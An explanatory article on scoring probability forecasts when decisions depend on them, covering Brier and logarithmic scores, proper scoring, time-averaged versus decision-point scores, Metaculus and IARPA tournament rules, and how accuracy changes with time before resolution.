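# Scoring AI forecasts and risk estimates when decisions depend on them

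## What does it mean to score a forecast at a decision point?

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.30 for rain tomorrow or 0.60 for a parliament passing a bill by June. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists weather, flood risk, finance, epidemiology and preventive medicine among the fields that now routinely issue such forecasts. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and expressing the difference as a number.

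Many questions stay open for weeks or months, and forecasters who follow the news update their probabilities as it arrives. A forecast stream is the series of probabilities from the day a question opens to the day it resolves (the day the answer becomes known). People who rely on a stream usually have to act before it ends. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on forecasts reissued at regular intervals, notes that in many applications the decision falls between the first forecast and the date it concerns. The decision point is the moment after which a forecast can no longer change a particular choice.

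There are two natural ways to score a stream of forecasts. A time-averaged score is the mean of the forecaster's scores over every day the question was open. A spot score is the score of the forecast in place at a specified time, and the decision point is an obvious choice. Which of two people forecast better can depend on which score is used.

### Scoring a single probability

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score that most later work on forecasting tournaments builds on. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Forecasting 0.50 every time scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

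Brier's version also adds the squared error on the opposite outcome ("no rain"), so it runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, it is always double the simpler score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten rain forecasts and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the simpler 0 to 1 scale. A forecaster who couldn't tell wet periods from dry ones could have done no better than 0.21, by forecasting a 0.30 chance of rain every time.

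The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 0.70 forecast of snow scores 0.357 if it snows and 1.204 if it stays dry. The two scores differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a bad Brier score, 1, but an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, scores its users with the Brier rule, while Metaculus, another such site, uses a logarithmic one.

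### Why a proper score rewards honesty

In 1950, Brier worried that forecasters were "playing the system". Working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather, so a forecaster might publish something other than what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

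For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot control it. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.70, 0.25 from reporting 0.50, and 0.30 from reporting 1.00. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

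Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. If the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 0.70 and 0.30 for a dishonest 1.00, and so has a reason to exaggerate. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives a general version of this argument. It also proposes the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score and flips it so that higher is better, and describes the index as strictly proper. On a single question, though, the square root of the squared error is the plain distance again, as a reader pointed out beneath the post. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a forecaster whose pay depended on it would have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

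Under a proper scoring rule, perfectly informed and honest forecasts score best in the long run, but two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them a probability of 1.00 and the tenth 0.001, while another gave each event 0.60. The first has the better average Brier score (0.100 against 0.160), and the second has the better average logarithmic score (0.511 against 0.691). Waghmare and Ziegel add that this kind of disagreement can persist even with infinite data, so whoever chooses the rule has to choose it for the application.

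### Calibration and discrimination

A single probability is hard to check, because a forecast that gives a 0.30 chance of rain may have been good even if it rains. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group of weather scientists, therefore recommends testing forecasts in sets. A set can be good in one respect and bad in another.

One quality of a good forecast is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about 20% happen. Another quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. In the 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecaster could tell when rain was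 more likely, but the highest probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of events that a forecast would correctly flag against the share of non-events it would wrongly flag, as the cut-off for raising an alarm is lowered. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two patients who fell ill had forecasts of 0.70 and 0.30, and three who stayed well had 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Of the six pairs of one ill and one well patient, the forecasts put five in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

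Halving all five forecasts changes every probability but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. JWGFVR therefore describes AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, since a forecast with good discrimination and poor calibration can be improved by relabelling its probabilities. That potential doesn't help someone who has to act on the forecast today unless the relabelling has already been done.

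The Brier score combines a term that penalizes miscalibration, a term that rewards the forecaster for separating cases with different frequencies, and a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The last term is small for rare events, so a forecast can score well without being informative. If something happens on 1% of occasions, a person who always says zero gets an average Brier score of 0.01.

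### Two forecasters and one launch

A firm must decide on day 20 whether to launch a product that uses a shared software library, which is code used in many companies' products. Two forecasters estimate the probability that someone will attack the library within 100 days. The attackers' choice does not depend on whether the firm launches, so the firm will learn the outcome either way. Forecaster A says 0.20 on each of the first 20 days and 0.95 from day 21 on. Forecaster B says 0.60 throughout. The attack comes on day 100.

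| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, days 1 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Forecast, days 21 to 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Brier score on each of days 1 to 20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Brier score on each of days 21 to 100 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Time-averaged Brier score | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Brier score on day 20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A's average Brier score is (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.0025) / 100 = 0.130. B's is 0.160, because B had the same error every day. A therefore does better on the time-averaged score, but on day 20, when the firm had to choose, A's score was four times as bad as B's. A's logarithmic score is also better than B's on average (0.363 to 0.511) and worse on day 20 (1.609 to 0.511).

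This happens because eighty of the hundred days fall after the decision, and A was nearly perfect on all of them. Those forecasts came too late for the launch decision, though they may have been useful for a different choice with its own decision point, such as whether to pull the product from the market.

The example shows only that the two ways of scoring can disagree. With one library and one outcome, it doesn't show that B is the better forecaster, or even that B's forecast on day 20 was the better one. If the evidence available on day 20 justified a chance of 0.20, A was exactly right and the attack was a one-in-five event that happened to occur. A's expected Brier score on that day would then have been 0.16 and B's 0.32. If the evidence justified 0.60, the expected scores would have been 0.40 for A and 0.24 for B. The expected scores are equal if the evidence justified 0.40, and one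 attack is not enough to determine whether the justified chance was above or below that.

Whether the gap between 0.20 and 0.60 would have mattered to the firm depends on its action threshold, the probability above which it would take the precaution, here delaying the launch. That threshold depends on the cost of a delay relative to the harm of launching into an attack. If the threshold is between 0.20 and 0.60, the firm launches if it uses A's forecast and delays if it uses B's. With a threshold of 0.10 it delays on either forecast, and with a threshold of 0.80 it launches on either, so in those cases the large difference in scores on day 20 corresponds to no difference in what the firm does.

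### What the score is for

People score forecasts for different reasons, and a score that suits one may not suit another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, separate using scores to elicit careful and honest judgments from using them to measure and rank existing forecasts. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes forecasts that match the forecaster's real judgment, forecasts that match events, and forecasts that benefit their users. When a stream of forecasts has a decision somewhere along it, three purposes are worth separating: finding skilled forecasters, motivating them, and deciding whether to rely on a particular forecast.

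An organiser who wants to find skilled people needs a lot of evidence, because luck dominates any small sample. A time-averaged score uses every day of every question and gives credit for noticing news quickly, a skill that A may have. But a hundred daily scores on the library question all depend on the same attack, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred separate tests would. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others.

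The way a firm scores its forecasters can affect their effort as well as their honesty. If the firm pays them for their average accuracy over all 100 days, they have a reason to keep watching the library until the end. If it pays only for accuracy on day 20, and says so in advance, a sensible forecaster works hard for 20 days and then stops. This suits a firm with only one decision to make, but not one that will want to know on day 50 whether to withdraw the product.

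A forecaster's average score is least helpful when someone is deciding whether to rely on a forecast. On day 20, the firm has A's forecast of 0.20. It wants to know how often the event happened when A earlier gave a forecast near 0.20 on a similar question with a similar amount of time left. A's average over whole streams mixes that record with forecasts from later days, when A knew more. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the general point that the weight on each date depends on how the forecast is used and is not inherent in forecasting. For example, a person deciding whether to wash a car cares about the rain forecast for the next day or two.

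A forecast can be accurate at the moment of decision and still not be useful. JWGFVR's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always correct but helps almost nobody. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) tests the usefulness of weather models by working out which action a user should take given each forecast, then comparing the cost the forecast led the user to expect with the cost that followed.

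Deciding how far to rely on a particular forecast on a particular day used to be a problem only for the few institutions that could afford good forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander reports paying $8 and waiting five minutes for an AI system to answer a question that a team of expert human forecasters would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to research. In the tests behind *OracleProto* (2026), each call to a forecasting model cost about one cent, excluding search charges. AI forecasts are now about as good as those of the best humans on ordinary questions, and a firm can order a new one on the morning of day 20. An average score over forecast streams that ran to day 100 is a poor guide to how far the firm should trust that forecast.

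## How are forecasts that change over time scored now?

Most forecasting sites and tournaments give a changing forecast a single score by averaging over time. Organisers have to decide how to score days without a forecast and how much weight to give each day, and these choices can change who ranks first.

### From a stream to one number

Forecasters rarely enter a new probability every day, so organisers carry the last one forward until the forecaster changes it. This assumes that the forecaster still believes the old number, which is doubtful when a question has a deadline. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) discusses a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office within about six months. Suppose a forecaster starts at 66% with 182 days to go, and the risk is the same every day. If the prime minister is still in office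 halfway through, the chance of a departure in the remaining 91 days is 1 − (1 − 0.66)^(1/2), or 42%. A forecaster who hasn't logged in since the first day still has 66% on record, and that number becomes less accurate each week even if there is no news.

The next step is to average the daily scores, first within each question and then across questions. The US intelligence research agency IARPA did this in the forecasting tournament it sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the formula. With J questions, and n the number of days a question was open,

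question score = (sum of the daily Brier scores) / n

overall score = (sum of the question scores) / J

Averaging in two steps gives every question the same influence. Suppose a competitor averages 0.30 on a question open for 10 days and 0.10 on a question open for 190 days. The two-step average is 0.20. Pooling all 200 daily scores would give 0.11, because the long question accounts for 95% of them. The drawback of the two-step average is that one day on the short question counts as much as 19 days on the long one.

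### Days without a forecast

IARPA required its competing teams to submit a forecast every day, but individual forecasters join questions late or skip them. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of handling the days before someone's first forecast. Here, dₜ is a forecaster's Brier score on day t, T is the number of days the question was open, and s is the day of the first forecast.

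The plain Brier average leaves the blank days out:

plain average = (sum of dₜ from day s to day T) / (T − s + 1)

Schuler and colleagues list 22 studies of forecasting skill, of which 19 used this version. The 19 include the early research that identified "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in the IARPA tournament. The weakness of this version is that forecasters can improve their scores by waiting until the answer is nearly clear.

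The mean daily Brier score fills each blank day with mₜ, the mean score of everyone who did have a forecast that day:

mean daily score = (sum of mₜ from day 1 to day s − 1, plus sum of dₜ from day s to day T) / T

The ignorance-prior Brier score fills each blank day with the score of an uninformed forecast. For a yes-or-no question that forecast is 0.50, which scores 0.25 whatever happens (0.5 on the 0 to 2 scale that Schuler and colleagues use):

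ignorance-prior score = (0.25 × (s − 1), plus sum of dₜ from day s to day T) / T

A third forecaster in the library example shows how much this matters. Forecaster C makes no forecast for 90 days and then gives 0.95 for the last ten, long after A reached that number.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier average | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.0025 |
| Mean daily Brier score | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.137 |
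| Ignorance-prior Brier score | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.225 |

C ranks first, second or last depending only on how the organiser handles the 90 days when C submitted nothing. The mean daily score still favours C, because C gets credit for A's improvement on day 21 though C noticed nothing.

Filling blank days with the group's mean score also encourages forecasters to copy the crowd. On day 1, A forecasts 0.20 and B forecasts 0.60. Their scores average 0.40, so C gets a score of 0.40 for leaving the day blank. If C had instead entered the average of their forecasts, which is also 0.40, C would have received a better score of 0.36. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, because the score is a squared error, the average forecast's score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. Someone who knows nothing about a question therefore does at least as well by copying the crowd as by leaving the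 question blank.

### Questions that end early

Some questions close as soon as the event happens. If the organiser averages daily scores only over the days the question was open, even the Brier score stops being proper. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, zero for the other fifty.

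If the event happens, the two weeks at p make up the whole average. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and it is lowest at p = 0.74. An honest report of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.081, and the inflated report has an expected score of 0.026, less than a third as much. The forecaster should exaggerate because an early "yes" gives the opening days far more influence than an eventual "no" does.

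Good Judgment Open scored its users this way when Sempere and Lawsen wrote. They found that the crowd's forecasts on the Thai question started too high, as expected from the incentive, but one question is weak evidence and they doubt that anyone did it on purpose. The company behind the site told them that it already knew of the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. Its in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. The distortion is largest when most of the danger is in the near future and the question stays open long afterwards. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question about nuclear war within two years, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

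The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length instead of its actual length. Both terms in the formula are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 0.10 again. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same correction, in which every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close counts as zero. Users find this confusing because someone who correctly foresaw an early event gets a small score. The principle is that an organiser may give days different weights but must fix those weights before anyone knows the outcome.

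### Giving late errors more weight

Schuler and colleagues want days to count unequally. They propose a late-weighted score, the time-weighted Brier score, in which each day t has a weight wₜ that rises towards the end of the question:

time-weighted score = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … up to day T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … up to day T)

A day without a forecast again scores 0.25. They recommend linear weights by default, wₜ = t, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1.

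In the library example, the weights for days 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, of which the first 20 days have only 210. These days supply 4% of the total weight instead of 20%. A's score is

(210 × 0.64 + 4,840 × 0.0025) / 5,050 = 0.029

and B's is still 0.160. Equal weights put A slightly ahead, and linear weights put A ahead by a factor of more than five. Late weighting thus moves the result further away from the comparison on day 20, when B had the better score.

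The weights can rise in other ways, and Schuler and colleagues suggest matching them to how information is likely to arrive. Square-root weights suit a vote count, where the early returns are the most informative, and would give A a score of 0.061. Exponential weights suit a football match that stays goalless until the last minutes. On a 100-day question, they put 63% of the weight on the final day, so the score depends mostly on that day's forecast.

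The argument for late weighting is that forecasting usually gets easier as the end approaches, because there is more and better evidence, and a mistake made when forecasting is easy is a worse sign about the forecaster than one made when it is hard. Schuler and colleagues conclude that someone who starts wrong and ends right has more foresight than someone who starts right and ends wrong, though they admit this seems counterintuitive. They argue that the second person's good start was probably luck, since a person who really understood the question would not have abandoned the right answer as the evidence for it grew.

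In a footnote they consider the objection that an accurate early forecast may be worth more because people often have to decide early. They reply that only early forecasts that come from real foresight help managers consistently, because lucky ones will be followed by unlucky ones. They add that managers often revise or reverse decisions in response to later forecasts, so bad late forecasts do damage too.

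The first reply shows that one accurate early forecast proves little, but not that early forecasts should count less. If luck evens out over time, someone whose day-20 forecasts are accurate across two hundred questions is good at forecasting on day 20, and the direct way to find them is to score day 20. The strength of the second reply depends on the decision. It has some force for a production plan that managers adjust every month, but not for a product launch the firm can't undo.

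The main argument also has a problem. If late forecasting is easy, most people will do it well, and late scores will do little to distinguish excellent forecasters from ordinary ones. The manuscript *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and comes earlier than other good forecasts. By that definition, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% a year ahead is better than doing it five days ahead. The time-weighted score rewards an early start only by assigning 0.25 to each blank day, and giving later days more weight shrinks that penalty. A forecaster who starts on day 51 of a 100-day question and is perfect from then on scores 0.125 with equal weights and 0.063 with linearly increasing weights.

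Giving later days more weight also worsens the problem of questions that end early, if the organiser adds up the weights only to the day of resolution. In the example of the 10% chance in two weeks, weights that increase linearly by day raise the best report from 74% to about 99%.

Schuler and colleagues prove that their score is strictly proper, but this does not justify giving late days more weight, since the same would be true with weights that fell over time. When weights are fixed in advance, each day's forecast affects only its own term in the sum, so an honest forecast is best on every day with a positive weight. In the IARPA data, the linear version gave nearly the same picture of who was skilled as the ignorance-prior version with equal weights, so the treatment of blank days may matter more in practice than the slope of the weights.

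### What Metaculus does

Metaculus's published rules combine several of these ideas. Its Baseline score is the logarithmic score rescaled so that 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus illustrates how it averages scores over time with a five-day question that resolves "yes". A forecaster enters nothing on day 1, 40% on day 2, 70% on day 3, nothing new on day 4 and 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. In practice the site uses exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for a twenty-fourth of a day.

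The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, and the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A day without a forecast counts as 0 on both the Baseline and Peer scores. On the Baseline score, 0 is what an uninformed forecast earns, so this is the ignorance-prior method, while on the Peer score it is what someone exactly as good as the others would earn, so this is the mean daily method.

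Metaculus also reports coverage, the share of the time a question is open during which a forecaster has a forecast in place. In its older tournaments, prize money depended on both coverage and accuracy. Since March 2024, it has ranked tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, and divided prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. A forecaster who is better than the crowd therefore gains by forecasting early and answering every question.

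Copying was a serious weakness of the original tournament rules. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple program copying the crowd's median forecast on every question would have come first in one of its tournaments and won about 15% of the prize pool. Ten copies of the program would probably have taken most of the money without adding any information.

Metaculus responded by hiding the crowd forecast at the start of each question. A program could still answer 50% until the crowd forecast appeared and then copy it. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put this program in the bottom half. Hiding it throughout would measure individual skill even better, but the public would have no forecast to read. Hidden periods on ordinary questions last only two or three days by default. In a reply in *Metaculus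 introduces new forecast scores*, the site concedes that copying the crowd at all times still earns a high Baseline score.

A spot score on Metaculus usually uses the forecast standing at the end of the hidden period. By then everyone has had the same few days to think, nobody has seen the crowd's answer, and nobody loses points for failing to check the news in the following months. These are good reasons to use spot scores when comparing people with programs, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus uses head-to-head spot Peer scores to compare professional forecasters with AI systems. But the site chose the date to prevent copying, so it matches the date of a real decision only by chance.

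### What each schedule encourages

In an essay on its scoring trade-offs, Metaculus says it averages scores over time because it wants forecasters to keep updating, so that readers can always find a current forecast. It admits that someone with excellent judgment but little spare time can get a poor score for not logging in. The table shows the main incentive under each method.

| What the organiser scores | What pays off for the forecaster |
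|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | Waiting until the answer is nearly clear |
| Average with blank days at the group's mean score | Copying the group early, and working only on questions where one knows more |
| Average with blank days at 0.25 | Starting early and updating constantly |
| Late-weighted average | Saving most of the effort for the end |
| Average difference from other forecasters | Finding questions that others have stopped updating |
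| One announced date | Ignoring every other day |

Whether constant updating counts as a skill depends on what the organiser wants to know. Someone who looks at two forecasters' numbers on a random day should prefer the one who updates daily, other things being equal, because that forecast is more current. But a firm hiring one of them for its own decisions can pay the forecaster to check the news on the morning of day 20, so it wants to know who judges evidence better when both are paying attention. A score averaged over days mixes how often forecasters update with how well they judge evidence.

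Carrying forecasts forward can leave questions stale. Suppose everyone on a question has stood at 30% for weeks when a news report makes the event almost certain. A newcomer who enters 95% before the others update earns 115 Peer points a day if the event happens. Ten such days on a 100-day question add 11.5 points to the newcomer's average, while the median Peer score on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions was 2 as of November 2023. Correcting the old number helps readers, but the points are evidence that the newcomer reads the news and little evidence of how well they would have forecast before the report.

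Changing which days count doesn't stop forecasters from improving their scores by avoiding certain questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) will expect to worsen that average by answering any question whose true chance is between 20% and 80%, even if they know the chance exactly. Those are often the questions on which a decision-maker most needs help. Rewarding activity can instead encourage people to answer many questions with little thought. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* discusses the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023, under which a person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore a person who spent an hour researching one. The site's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that more forecasts made the site more useful and that the best lazy strategy was to repeat the existing crowd forecast, which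 at least left that forecast unchanged. Both systems used proper scoring rules, which give people a reason to report honestly once they answer, but not necessarily a reason to answer the right questions or think hard about them.

Metaculus has considered two alternatives that would not require forecasters to update. It could score only the last forecast each person makes before the crowd forecast is revealed, or it could score each person's current forecast 10% of the way through a question's life. The second option gives people more time to make a first forecast but may let them see the crowd forecast beforehand. Metaculus thinks either option would do more to reward judgment. However, neither would give forecasters a reason to return after the scored forecast is set.

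### Choosing the scoring date

An organiser who scores forecasts from only one date has to decide whether to announce it. If forecasters know the date, they can stop work once it has passed, and they have no reason to be honest before it. In a contest where people see one another's forecasts and the scoring date is day 20, someone could post a misleading number on day 10 and correct it just before day 20.

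Suppose instead that the organiser fixes a date and keeps it secret. Forecasters then have to treat every day as one that might count. Someone who thinks there is a probability πₜ that the secret date is day t has an expected score of

π₁d₁ + π₂d₂ + … up to day T

which is a time-weighted score with that person's guesses as the weights. They should be honest on every day they consider possible. If they work out that the date must fall in the first month, they can stop after a month.

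If the scoring day is drawn at random, forecasters cannot guess which day will count. When every day is equally likely, the expected score equals the time-averaged score, so forecasters have the same incentives as under averaging. The score on any one question is much noisier, however. A's average was 0.130, but a random draw would give A 0.64 one time in five and 0.0025 otherwise. The advantage is that the organiser can ask for a fresh forecast on the chosen day instead of carrying an old one forward, and can make the draw favour days when decisions tend to be made. The draw has to cover the planned length of the question. If the chosen day falls after the question has resolved, the score must be zero, or forecasters will again have an incentive to exaggerate early risks.

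Choosing which date's forecast to score in hindsight can distort forecasts, because the choice can depend on what happened. If a reviewer scores the day-20 forecast when an attack occurred and the final forecast when it didn't, the day-20 forecast counts only when there is an attack, so the best report on day 20 is 1.00, whatever the forecaster believes. Inquiries that examine old warnings only after a disaster create this incentive, because they blame people who gave low probabilities and never find those who gave high probabilities before nothing happened. Weights estimated afterwards carry a similar risk. Schuler and colleagues say an organiser could set weights by counting newspaper reports or online searches, but they recommend choosing weights beforehand, since forecasters can't be guided by a score they don't yet know.

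The scoring date can also depend on the forecasts themselves. *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, by Ling and Manek, shows that when an organiser chooses later questions based on earlier answers, rules that are proper for a single question can reward dishonesty. Letting forecasts determine the scoring date can cause the same problem. Suppose a firm acts on the first day that a forecast goes above 0.50, and scores the forecaster on that day only. A forecaster believes 0.55 today and expects to know the answer tomorrow. Reporting 0.55 has an expected Brier score of 0.2475. Reporting 0.50 and waiting leads to a perfect score if the event is coming, and to no score if it isn't. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to withhold the warning for a day, which may be when the firm most needs it. Firms tend to act when a forecast alarms them, so an organiser who wants to score decision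 points needs dates from an outside schedule, such as a board meeting or a planned launch.

### A hundred scores from one outcome

Averaging over days adds little to a score's reliability, because the daily scores on a question share one outcome. In the library example, that outcome decides whether A or B looks better. If there had been no attack and both had made the same forecasts, A would have scored 0.04 on each of the first 20 days and 0.9025 on each of the other 80, so A's average would have been 0.730 instead of 0.130. B's average would have been 0.360 instead of 0.160.

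The size of the effect depends on the correlation between daily scores. If each of n daily scores has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With an illustrative correlation of ρ = 0.9, the average of 100 daily scores has a variance of σ² × (1 + 99 × 0.9) / 100, or 0.901σ². This is about 10% lower than the variance of a single score, and the standard error, its square root, is about 5% lower. If the scores were independent (ρ = 0), averaging them would cut the variance by 99%. The 100 correlated scores therefore contain about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. More days would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below 0.9σ².

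The true correlation will vary. Scores on neighbouring days are usually closer than scores months apart, and scores are less correlated on a question with a dramatic turn in the middle than on a quiet one. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 days would roughly halve the variance, which is equivalent to averaging about two independent scores. Daily averaging does stop the result from depending on which single day is chosen. A's score was 0.64 on day 20 and 0.0025 on day 21, so an organiser with no reason to choose either day is better off averaging, but a firm that had to decide on day 20 has a reason to use that day's score.

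Adding questions improves precision much more than adding days. Ten unrelated questions open for 100 days each produce 1,000 daily scores, but if the daily scores on each question have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, they contain only about as much information as 11 independent scores. Scoring 100 unrelated questions on one day each would produce about nine times as much. When Metaculus first tried ranking users by their average Peer score, which was already an average over time, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It now adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 to the record of anyone who has answered fewer than 40. The outcomes of different questions can also share a cause, as with ten questions about the same war, and Metaculus usually gives less weight to tournament questions that it judges to be highly correlated with others.

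## What do forecasting tournaments show about early and late accuracy?

Forecasts usually become more accurate as a question nears resolution. New information explains part of the improvement, and it gives people a reason to delay a decision if waiting does little harm. But average scores can also improve because the mix of open questions has changed, or because better forecasters make more of the late forecasts, and neither would help someone who waited. Separating these causes requires following the same questions, and ideally the same forecasters, over time.

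### The same questions at different dates

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions from the first three years of the IARPA tournament. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a university team so far ahead of its four rivals that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years. For each forecast, the researchers checked whether the answer the person thought most likely was right.

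In the first month of the tournament, forecasters were 59% confident on average and right 57% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. Because the questions had changed, Moore and colleagues also compared forecasts on the same question as its closing date approached. Accuracy still rose, and confidence rose at about the same rate, staying slightly too high throughout. By contrast, in an older experiment they cite, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy.

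Forecasts kept improving until the end. The average Brier score on a question's last day was 29% lower than the average over its last week, so "final" accuracy depends on which days are included.

Near-certain forecasts were the least reliable. Forecasts made with complete certainty were right 84% of the time, while those made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest for extreme forecasts made early in the forecasting period. Good average calibration therefore gives limited assurance to a firm that has to decide early using a forecast of 99%.

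In IARPA's follow-up tournament, average accuracy also improved steadily over the last 12 weeks before resolution in both seasons (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*). The analysis included only questions that had been open for at least 12 weeks, so shorter questions could not distort the trend by entering the average partway through.

*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) gives stock prices on a fixed date as an example of something people should forecast better as the date approaches. If older forecasts are less accurate, anyone combining a crowd's forecasts has to choose between using many of them and using only recent ones. The Good Judgment Project gave older forecasts less weight when combining them.

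### When the set of questions changes

Metaculus has published the accuracy of its forecasts at different times before resolution. The table shows average Brier scores as of 2023 for the community forecast (a median that gives more weight to recent predictions) and for a forecast that the site's algorithm built from the same users' predictions.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community forecast | Algorithm's forecast |
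|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| One month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| Six months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| One year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Three years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Five years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The algorithm's accuracy on the same questions probably falls faster with distance from resolution than the table suggests. Its forecast seems hardly worse a year ahead than a month ahead, but the rows compare different questions, because only 334 had been open long enough to have a score a year before resolution. Longer questions on Metaculus also resolved "yes" less often, which makes a good Brier score easier to get.

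A changing set of questions can even reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a site has 100 hard questions that are open for one month and 100 easy ones that are open for a year. Forecasts on the easy questions score 0.10 a year before resolution and 0.06 a month before. Forecasts on the hard ones score 0.20 a month before. The site's average rises from 0.10 to 0.13, so forecasts appear to get worse as resolution approaches, although they improved on the easy questions, the only ones scored at both times.

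Something like this seems to have happened on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports an average Brier score of 0.162 for predictions made less than a year ahead and a better (lower) 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead. The mix of experienced and inexperienced users was similar at each distance, so the long-range questions were probably easier, which would make this reversal an example of Simpson's paradox.

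Metaculus's scores on questions about AI were much worse than its average. The community forecast scored 0.198 at resolution, on 46 questions. A year before resolution, it scored 0.254 on 13 questions, which is no better than forecasting 50% every time. The algorithm's forecast scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions, so the users' predictions contained useful information, but 13 questions about one fast-moving field are too few to tell how much.

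Another problem with measuring accuracy by time before resolution is that nobody knows the resolution date in advance if a question can end early. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in each month of a year, and the question closes as soon as it happens. A perfectly calibrated forecaster updates their forecast on the first of every month. The event happens in 46% of such questions. If a researcher later collects the forecast from the start of the month in which each question ended, those forecasts will average only 16%. The forecaster seems to have badly underestimated the risk, but only because the researcher used the outcome to choose the dates.

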